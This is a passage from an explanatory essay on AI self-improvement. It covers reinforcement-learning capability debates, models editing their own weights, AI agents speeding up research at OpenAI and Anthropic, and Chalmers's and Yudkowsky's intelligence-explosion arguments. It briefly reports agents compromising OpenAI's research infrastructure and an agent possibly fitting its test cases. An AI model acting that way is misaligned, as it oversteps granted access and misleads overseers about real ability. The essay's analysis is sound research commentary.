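The adjusted training avoided the losses, but it clearly raised pass@256 only on AIME 2025, where the rise from 53.3% to 63.3% amounts to three of the 30 problems. These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't have to reduce the range of problems a model can solve, but weaker evidence that it expands that range.

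Cai and colleagues got a larger increase with outside help. In each of three rounds, they looked for problems the model could barely solve or not solve within 256 attempts. They trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, then used reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than the base models', whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The new ideas presumably came from the teacher, so the result supports Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation at least as much as it contradicts their finding about reinforcement learning.

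The effect may also depend on the subject. *INFUSER* (2026) describes a self-training method whose model outscored its base model on four maths tests at up to 128 attempts per problem. On a test of general reasoning, the base model caught up at four attempts and then scored higher.

### Tasks that take many steps

Reinforcement learning seems to add more ability when a model has to act, see what happens and act again. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model with 7 billion weights to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed a second search that depended on the first. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model must first find out who the director is. With 64 attempts at each question, the base model solved 77% of these questions and the retrained model solved 81%. When the two searches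 were independent, the figures were 82% and 86%.

Across both sets, the retrained model gained ten questions that the base model had missed and lost two that it had solved. Some of that is chance, since the retrained model also gained three and lost three on maths problems, which the training did not cover. But ten gains against two losses are harder to explain by chance alone. A second model, trained to imitate expert searches on the same training questions, solved only 73 of the questions with dependent searches, fewer than the base model.

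*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect in an agent that searches documents. After three rounds of training, the agent's best of two attempts beat the base model's best of sixteen. The base model might still have caught up if given hundreds of attempts.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave a retrained model and its base model the same half-finished tasks and compared their next steps. The retrained model's step was better only 46.8% of the time in a programming task and 42.8% of the time in a simple grid game. But after the researchers inserted a mistake, it made the better choice about two thirds of the time in both. It seems to have become better at recovering from errors, which helps only if it has enough turns left. Much of its advantage disappeared when the researchers cut the number of turns.

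*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how greater reliability could make new tasks possible for a model. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will complete the task less than once in a thousand attempts, and has only a 5% chance of completing it at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 95% per step, it will complete the task 36% of the time, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

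A scaffold might achieve the same thing without training. If a program can check each step, the base model can retry the ones it gets wrong, and it gets a step right within three tries 97% of the time. The case that training adds ability is stronger when nothing can check the steps. A model also seems limited in what it can build from its existing skills. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills only if earlier training had taught them the separate skills.

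These results fit the view in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the dispute. The review suggests that reinforcement learning mostly improves reliability on problems a model can already solve, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of the model's ability.

### Problems with counting attempts

A model can get the right answer for the wrong reason. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers, all of which a base model solved when given 8,192 attempts at each. Picking among the 30 answers at random would give an 89% chance of solving any given problem within just 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues anticipated this issue and read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. Of the 25 problems in one set that the base model had answered correctly, 24 had at least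 one solution with correct reasoning. They also found the same crossing curves in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Guessing therefore can't explain their whole result, though it may exaggerate the base models' ability in maths.

A long run of failures also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail 64 times in a row more than half the time. It takes about 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the chance is below 1%. The chance is never exactly zero, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof, given unlimited attempts. Pass@k is therefore informative only when k is a number of attempts that someone could realistically make.

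Contamination could also distort the comparison, because the pretraining text may include the test problems and their answers. If a base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts because it partly memorized the solution, researchers may credit it with reasoning ability it doesn't have and conclude that retraining added nothing. Dragoi and colleagues reduced this risk by using problems generated by a program.

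They also measured how many problems a model solves reliably, meaning at least four times out of five. On problems of a different kind from those in training, the base model reliably solved 1.1% and the best retrained version 23.3%. Reliability matters to anyone who can't check the answers. A patient who asks whether two drugs are safe together needs the first answer to be right, because they couldn't pick out one correct answer among 256.

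### Models that help to change their own weights

In most of these experiments, people choose the problems and the training algorithm adjusts the weights. In some newer systems, a model does part of this work.

In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues introduced SEAL, in which a model writes its own training material. The model reads a passage and writes notes on what follows from it, and an ordinary training algorithm fine-tunes the model on those notes. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for writing notes that lead to better answers. The trained model correctly answered 47.0% of questions about passages it could no longer see, compared with 33.5% for a model fine-tuned on the passages alone. A simpler scaffold could show the model the passage again. Zhang and Li (2026) note in *Recursive Self-Editing* that SEAL discards the changed weights after each episode, so its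 improvements don't accumulate.

In *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the logs of an agent built on GPT-OSS-120B and chose whether to rewrite the agent's scaffold or train its weights by reinforcement learning. In all three tasks, Claude worked on the scaffold until progress stalled, then trained the weights.

When the agent had to name the charge from descriptions of Chinese criminal cases, scaffold changes raised its accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%, and training raised it further to 70.1%. The agent also wrote a program for a calculation used to predict protein structures. Scaffold changes cut the program's running time to 12,483 microseconds, and training cut it to 1,017, beating the previous record of 1,161. In a third task, cleaning up data on gene activity, training raised the score from 0.241 to 0.289.

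The gains are large, but they may not mean the model became more able. In the legal task, the agent's training attempts were programs run on the test cases, so it may have learned what worked on that particular test. The gain on the gene data came from two lines of code that round the results to whole numbers and remove negative values, which a programmer could quickly add to the old scaffold. The faster program is the best evidence of new ability, but Hebbar and colleagues did not compare the trained model with an untrained one given as many attempts as the training used.

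### Editing weights without training

The most direct approach lets a model choose new values for its own weights. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) call this self-rewriting in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, its graded answers to practice problems and a programming session in which it could read and change a copy of its weights and test the edited copy against the original. Its best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 maths problems it had never seen.

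Fan and colleagues started each of eight consecutive sessions from the original weights, so their report that accuracy "only rises" over the sessions does not describe eight improvements that built on one another. The model withdrew its edit in five sessions and submitted one in the other three, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. Two of the three edited models were clearly better than the original.

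The best edit changed one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type. It seems to have helped mainly by getting the model to finish its answers. On one problem, the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. The edited model reached that limit less often. This is useful, but a scaffold that detected the repetition and restarted the model might recover many of the same answers.

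Smaller models from the same family did much worse. The model with 2 billion weights made no edit. The 4-billion model withdrew its edits after scoring zero with them in its own tests. The 9-billion model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy on unseen problems from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability of models to rewrite themselves emerges with scale, but they compared only a few sessions. The largest model also withdrew its edit when it had the same limit on answer length as the smaller ones. It succeeded in sessions with a shorter limit, which left time for more tests.

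The largest model also repaired a copy of itself that the researchers had damaged by replacing some weights with noise. The copy's accuracy rose from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Like thyroid treatment, this restored part of a lost ability.

In Zhang and Li's system, SelfWrite, Qwen3.8-27B proposed eight edits to its own weights in each of five generations. The system tested them on 500 problems hidden from the model and kept the best edit if it raised the score. The edited model then proposed the next eight. The first four generations gained 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 points, and the fifth gained nothing.

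Choosing the best of eight edits by score tends to exaggerate the gain on the problems used to choose it, because the winner is often partly lucky. On 500 separate problems, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, equivalent to about seven more problems, so chance could account for much of the gain. The share of problems solved at least once in four attempts rose from 82.6% to 84.8%, but four attempts are too few to show that the base model couldn't solve the problems it missed.

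### Which changes count as substantial upgrades

None of these systems clearly meets the threshold. When a program can check the answers, a known scaffold is to have the model make many attempts and keep one that passes. Given enough attempts, the base models that Yue and colleagues tested matched or beat the retrained ones this way. The attempts can run in parallel, so this need not take longer, though it uses more computation.

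When nobody can check the answers, that scaffold isn't available, and a large gain in reliability could meet the threshold. Dragoi and colleagues' results make this plausible, but the team trained and tested its models on maths problems with known answers. The results therefore can't show how far the reliability would carry over to questions such as the one about the two drugs.

The search agents probably gained some new ability, but solving a few more questions at least once in 64 attempts doesn't show that they can solve them reliably. SEAL, SIA and the two systems that edit weights directly made useful changes, but nobody has shown that their base models couldn't have matched them with a better scaffold or more attempts. Distillation comes closest to showing added ability, since the distilled model seems to have learned reasoning that its base model lacked, but it needed a teacher that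 could already reason that way.

Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion weights or fewer and fairly short training runs. Companies train their leading models for much longer and on many more problems, so the same methods may add more ability to those models.

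## New models, and how far AI systems now build them

Adjusting an existing model has produced no clear case of a substantial upgrade. Companies mostly get more capable systems by training a new model instead. They can give it a larger network, a different layout, more computing power and better data all at once.

Results on FrontierMath, a benchmark of mostly unpublished maths problems run by the research group Epoch AI, show how much this can achieve. The hardest part of the benchmark, Tier 4, has research-level problems that can take specialists weeks. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The model also solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved.

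The comparison is a little unfair to the older model, because the problems changed in between and newer models usually get better tools and more time. With the same tools and time, a 2025 model would probably score well above 5%, but it would have to solve nearly all the problems to show that the new model was no upgrade. Base models caught up with their retrained versions by making many attempts and keeping one that passed a check. That scaffold doesn't help here, because a model working on a FrontierMath problem has no answer to check against.

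Famous open problems are better evidence, since mathematicians had already tried everything they knew. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's mathematicians and its model Claude published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, in about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. People took part, so the proof doesn't measure the model alone, but no group of people working with an earlier model had managed it. Recent models are very probably substantial upgrades on those of mid-2025, though they are new models rather than improved versions of the old ones.

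### What a new design did for a Go program

When a company changes many parts of an AI system at once, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the model's design. In 2017, DeepMind's researchers isolated the effect of the design. Their program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol the year before, using one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. For its successor, AlphaGo Zero, they merged the two networks into one. They also used "residual" layers, which make deep networks easier to train by letting information skip some of the calculations.

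David Silver and colleagues then trained four networks on the same recorded games, one with neither change, two with one change each, and one with both. The residual layers added about 600 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another, and merging the networks added about 600 more. A player with a 600-point lead should win about 97% of the time. Since all four networks learned from the same games, the extra strength must have come from the design.

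Three days of play against itself also made AlphaGo Zero stronger, and it then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. But people had chosen its layout, its learning algorithm and the rule for when new weights replaced old ones, and the program could not change any of these. Its self-play was therefore optimisation, and the upgrade was the new layout that people had made.

### Computing power, data and algorithms

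Language models have improved for several reasons, which researchers compare by how much computing power each saves. A new algorithm that lets a company train an equally capable model with a third of the computing power has the same effect as tripling the computing power. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls severalfold each year, perhaps tenfold or more. This estimate includes gains from both better algorithms and better data, and relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

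Companies have also been using more computing power. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the growth for the largest models at four to five times a year between 2010 and 2024. These factors multiply, so it makes sense to compare their logarithms. If computing power grows 4.5-fold in a year and better algorithms and data save a factor of 3, the share of progress that comes from computing power is

ln 4.5 / (ln 4.5 + ln 3) ≈ 58%

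If the saving is instead a factor of 10, the share falls to 40%, so the estimates are too rough to show which contributed more.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compare the gains from better data with those from better algorithms. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 data consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, the public collections drew on the whole internet, and their makers trained programs to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model.

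Together, the two savings come to a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year, which is much less than Epoch AI's estimate. Model size may explain much of the difference. GPT-4 probably took about two million times as much computing power as Patel and Han's largest models, and some improvements are worth more at that scale.

Suppose a new layout halves the computing power a small model needs, and its advantage doubles each time the computing budget grows tenfold. With a budget a million times larger, it would cut the computing power needed by a factor of 128. Anyone who tested it only on small models would badly underestimate its advantage.

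Earlier research estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations in small models and added published estimates for the others, but could explain less than a 100-fold gain. Including advantages that grow with scale raised the total to nearly 7,000-fold. Most of that came from replacing older networks, which read text one piece at a time, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

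Data may follow the opposite pattern. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. They also think better training recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, since many things go wrong as networks grow. On that view, the contributions of algorithms and computing power are hard to separate, because progress depended on using them together.

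Some of the gain comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, though part of that gain may be greater reliability.

Whether better data raises a model's ceiling depends on what counts as the architecture. If the architecture is the network's layout, better data only helps training find better weights, and the ceiling stays the same. This definition is more useful to a company wondering how long it can keep improving its models without a new design. If the architecture is the finished weights, as it is for someone building a scaffold, a model trained on better data has a higher ceiling. This definition suits a comparison between two finished models.

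### What research agents do

People designed AlphaGo Zero without help from AlphaGo, but AI companies now use their models as agents throughout the work of building the next ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the company's research organisation. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that this had risen to $2,400 by October. These figures measure effort, so an agent that runs all night and fails adds as much to them as one that succeeds.

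In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied greatly by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but 25% of tasks writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users.

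These percentages cover only tasks that researchers chose to give agents, which are probably the ones they thought an agent could manage. This selection could also hide progress, because researchers who trust their agents more will give them harder work. According to OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote.

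Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives similar evidence. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One common economic model would multiply output by 8 to the power of coding's share of the work, so if coding were a third of the work, output would double. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, but said that others at METR disagreed (Kwa 2026). The estimate assumes that a line of AI-written code is worth as much as a line written before 2025, which may well be wrong, since AI systems can easily write ten lines where two would do.

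Researchers' own estimates don't settle the matter either. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and their median estimate was that AI had raised their output about fourfold. METR (2026) mentions another self-reported estimate, of about twofold, and urges caution with both.

Claude does best when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

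Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Since the researcher had chosen badly in every case, the figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers do. The improvement over five months is more informative, though a judge that favours answers like its own could affect that too. Anthropic says large gaps remain in the models' ability to choose goals.

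### METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic

Agents could do a lot of work without making progress much faster, for example if researchers were mostly waiting for computing power. METR tried to measure progress rather than the amount of work agents do. Its staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. METR takes no payment for such work, although the companies give it free access to their models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

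Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR used an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the growth in Anthropic's score since October 2025 with its growth over the previous year and a half. The score was rising 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. One explanation is that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

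*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speedup. They guess that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, that means it would be 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the true speedup is 1.4 times, AI makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Both calculations depend on the 80% figure, which METR describes as very uncertain.

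Outsiders can't fully check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, but that they were free to publish their main conclusions. The researchers add that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup, which makes their conclusions somewhat more credible.

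The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests instead that Anthropic's speedup may have come from starting large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents, which were not good enough then. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. If agents had caused a second speedup across the industry, one might expect the leading models to be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, but each company seems to have sped up only once.

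Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives this some support. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models, which were improving two to three times as fast as other models. METR also accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. The main disagreement is about what has kept progress fast since then, and the public evidence can't settle it.

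Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic, thinks the company has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has said only that it may do so imminently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

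### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Benchmark scores mix up the model with its scaffold and its thinking time. Pretraining loss measures the base model alone. The model reads a text it has never seen and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of *pᵢ*, its average loss over *N* tokens is

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p_N*)

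A lower loss means better predictions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that better prediction is the main source of progress in AI, and that most other techniques use the intelligence it produces. The post published a record that companies normally keep secret.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If OpenAI used the formula above, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Scaffolds and extra thinking time cannot produce such a change, so these losses are unusually direct evidence that the models themselves improved, at least at predicting the test text, which came from OpenAI's own code.

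The loss also began to fall much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results of 13 models and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Each further reduction in loss normally takes more computing power than the one before, so they would have expected a slowdown.

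In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks ordinary human research could explain the jump. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. On this account, the company solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated ideas and used computing power it had previously been unable to use well.

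OpenAI's figures fit this account. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 appeared within about a year of each other, and the loss fell by 0.08 between them. At the slow period's rate of 0.022 a year, that fall would have taken more than three and a half years, so progress in that period was unusually slow. The recent pace is at most about twice the pace between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This comparison rests on only two models, but it makes the sevenfold figure much less surprising.

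AI may still have contributed. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped to produce some of the insights about pretraining, but one remark doesn't show how much it helped. For comparison, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also shows loss falling over time. Kaplan warns that loss leaves out gains from reinforcement learning, so it would not have shown the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

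### Improvements that AI systems found

The most direct evidence would be an AI system finding a better design or training method that a company then used in a large model. There are a few examples, most of them modest.

In 2017, Google researchers ran an automated search for activation functions, the formulas that a network's units apply to their inputs. The search found one that multiplies the input by a number that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the input increases. Many large models, including Meta's Llama, now use that function. But people had written the search program and chosen the pieces it could combine, and other researchers had already proposed the same formula.

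In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system built on its Gemini models, had rewritten a routine used in training Gemini. The new version ran 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by about 1%. The improvement held at full scale, but it made training cheaper without changing the model's design.

AI agents have also had some success in public competitions. In the nanoGPT speedrun, people try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. METR (2026) reports that agents had received credit for four recent records by April 2026. Ideas from the contest can work in much larger models. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, used Muon, a procedure for adjusting weights that was first shown to work in the speedrun. People invented Muon, however, and METR warns that the agents' training data may have included useful tricks.

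One Anthropic project shows that a method that works on a small scale may not work as well on a larger one. The company asked AI agents to find a way for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. It measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% in 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. But their method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

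If the most valuable changes to a model's design work best at large scale, small experiments may not reveal them, and agents can't try thousands of ideas in full-sized training runs. Agents may be better suited to improving training data. Patel and Han cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks an automated researcher could have found many past data improvements by testing different collections of text. Companies also keep their best methods secret, so the shortage of public examples is only weak evidence that agents have found little.

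### Whether "self-improvement" is the right word

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as models building their successors "with little human intervention". Self-improvement in this sense has not happened. OpenAI's staff set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide when to scale up a model or stop. The company paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Anthropic also says that full self-improvement has not happened.

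A sceptic can go further and say that "self" is the wrong word in "self-improvement". Engineers have used computers to design better computer chips for decades, and few people would say that the computers were improving themselves. Today, a company improves as a whole, including its staff, chips, data and models. An existing Claude model does not itself improve when it helps to build the next one.

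Who did the work has little bearing on whether the upgrade is real. The student whose working memory doubled would have been upgraded even if a doctor had done all the work. Likewise, GPT-6 Astra can solve research problems that the models of 2025 could not, and it would be just as capable if people had written every line of its code.

The division of labour matters more for speed. If human decisions take up a tenth of a project's time, even infinitely fast agents can make it only ten times as fast, just as faster thinking helps little when researchers are mostly waiting for experiments. Anthropic argues that great insights are rare in AI and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is already good at. That would make the human share of the work small, but it might grow, because people would have ten times as many results to judge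 if agents produced ten times as many.

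## Whether one upgrade makes the next one possible

An upgrade doesn't necessarily make the next one possible. AlphaGo Zero's new network architecture made it much stronger at Go, but a stronger Go program is no better at designing Go programs. An intelligence explosion requires upgrades that help produce further upgrades, even after the easy ones have run out. Chalmers set out the case for such a sequence step by step, which makes it easier to see where it could fail.

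### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers calls a system "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" if it is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" if it is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, that AI will lead to AI+ within decades, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ within decades after that. Each prediction assumes that nothing stops people or machines from using the abilities they have. A nuclear war or a decision not to continue could stop them, and Chalmers thought such a decision was the most likely obstacle.

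He supports the first premise partly by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. In 2010 he would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades. The premise looks much more plausible now, and the debate has shifted to the other two premises.

The second, which he calls the extension premise, depends on whether people create AI by an "extendible method", one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at conceiving doesn't make babies more intelligent. Embryo selection extends the method a little, though choosing from twenty embryos instead of ten adds only about one IQ point. Copying a brain into a computer is not obviously extendible either, since even a perfect copy would be only as intelligent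 as the original. By contrast, programmers can improve almost any program, and developers can give a learning algorithm more data, more computing power or a better training procedure. Machine learning, which produced today's models, has been very extendible so far.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended forever. Chalmers replied that this premise needs only a small extension, from human level to slightly above it. That is a good reply, but it means that the case for any further increase rests entirely on his third premise, which he calls the amplification premise.

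### When gains keep coming and when they run out

The amplification premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a system 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, that system can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 50 generations, intelligence has reached

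1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117

times the starting level. But Chalmers also considers a case in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then a 2.5% gain, and so on. The total is then

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

The fourth generation already reaches 1.20, so all the later ones together add almost nothing. There are also cases in between.

| Size of each gain | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | Eventual limit |
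|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 2.59 | 117 | None |
| 10%, then nine tenths of the previous gain each time | 1.88 | 2.64 | 2.65 |
| 10% divided by the generation's number | 1.33 | 1.56 | None |
| 10%, then half of the previous gain each time | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

In the third row, intelligence grows without limit but takes more than 600 generations to double, so the lack of a ceiling matters little in practice. The first two rows start with the same gain and differ by only one percentage point in the second generation, yet after 50 generations one total is more than 40 times the other. Nobody could reliably distinguish these two rows using only one or two rounds of noisy test scores.

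McDermott pointed out that a series of shrinking gains can approach a limit. Chalmers answered that he had defined each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount, which rules out such a series. But defining the generations this way doesn't guarantee that anyone will be able to build the next one.

Chalmers's more substantial reply is that small differences in ability can produce large differences in results. Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing comparable. This is some evidence that returns to intelligence can be high, but Turing relied on other people's mathematics and engineering, and he did not create a mind slightly more intelligent than his own. Chalmers also says that a limited gain in intelligence could have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion if it came with a large gain in speed.

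The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. A chess program that gains 400 Elo points every year improves linearly on the Elo scale, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent multiply by ten each year. Chalmers accepts that his argument could succeed on one scale and fail on the logarithm of that scale, so he needs a scale that roughly matches what people mean by intelligence.

He also has a version that avoids the word. It requires only an ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. An explosion in programming ability would matter less if it brought no progress in medicine, for example.

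AIDE², the system that rewrites an AI research agent, provides a small test of a version of the proportionality thesis. Its improved agent was better at research than the one that human engineers built, but not measurably better at improving other agents. The test included only three runs of each, so the result is weak evidence against the thesis, but it shows that researchers can test it.

### Yudkowsky's equation

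Yudkowsky had made a similar argument with equations in December 2008. His essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* describes someone who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. They buy a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and spend that too, so their income is slightly higher but isn't growing. If they instead use the interest to buy more bonds, those bonds also pay interest, and their wealth grows exponentially.

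In the first case, the rate of earning stays constant whatever the person has already earned. In the second, it depends on what they have accumulated so far. Yudkowsky writes this as

dy/dt = f(y)

An AI system with capability *y* can improve itself at some rate f(y). If f(y) is proportional to *y*, capability grows exponentially. If f(y) = y² and *y* starts at 1, then y = 1/(1 − t) at time *t*, which reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and passes every finite number before t = 1. If f(y) falls to zero at some level, growth stops there.

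One can measure the strength of the feedback by adding to *y* from outside and seeing how much the rate changes. Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that they couldn't copy the technology. He guessed that the power of their chips would then double every 17 months instead of every 18, because a lack of computing power wasn't what limited the engineers. A commenter objected that nobody could design modern chips on much older computers. Yudkowsky thought the engineers would manage by linking many old machines.

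The result changes if the engineers are themselves programs running on the chips they design. The first doubling takes 18 months, but then they think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months and the one after that 4.5. The total approaches 36 months, at which point their speed would in theory become infinite. Yudkowsky didn't think this would happen. He also considered it the less interesting case, because the engineers become faster without becoming cleverer.

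### A compiler and EURISKO

Yudkowsky's first example of self-improvement that stops is the optimising compiler, which can normally speed itself up only once. He also considered a more favourable case, in which the compiler usually runs out of time before trying every improvement available to it. If it becomes 20% faster, it can try more of them, which might make it 24% faster in total, then 24.8%. Each gain leads to another only a fifth as large, so the total never exceeds 25%.

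EURISKO, Lenat's program from the early 1980s, could apply its rules of thumb to the rules themselves. For example, it began with a rule to investigate extreme cases and later added one to investigate cases close to the extremes. It designed a fleet that won a championship in the war game Traveller, though the program had never played a human before. But its changes to itself led to fewer and fewer useful new changes, and it eventually stopped improving even with Lenat's help. Yudkowsky thought it lacked the kind of abstract understanding that lets people skip most of the bad options.

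Other attempts besides EURISKO also failed. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) describes half a century of failed attempts to build a system that could keep improving itself, and notes that critics had begun to call the idea the "bootstrap fallacy".

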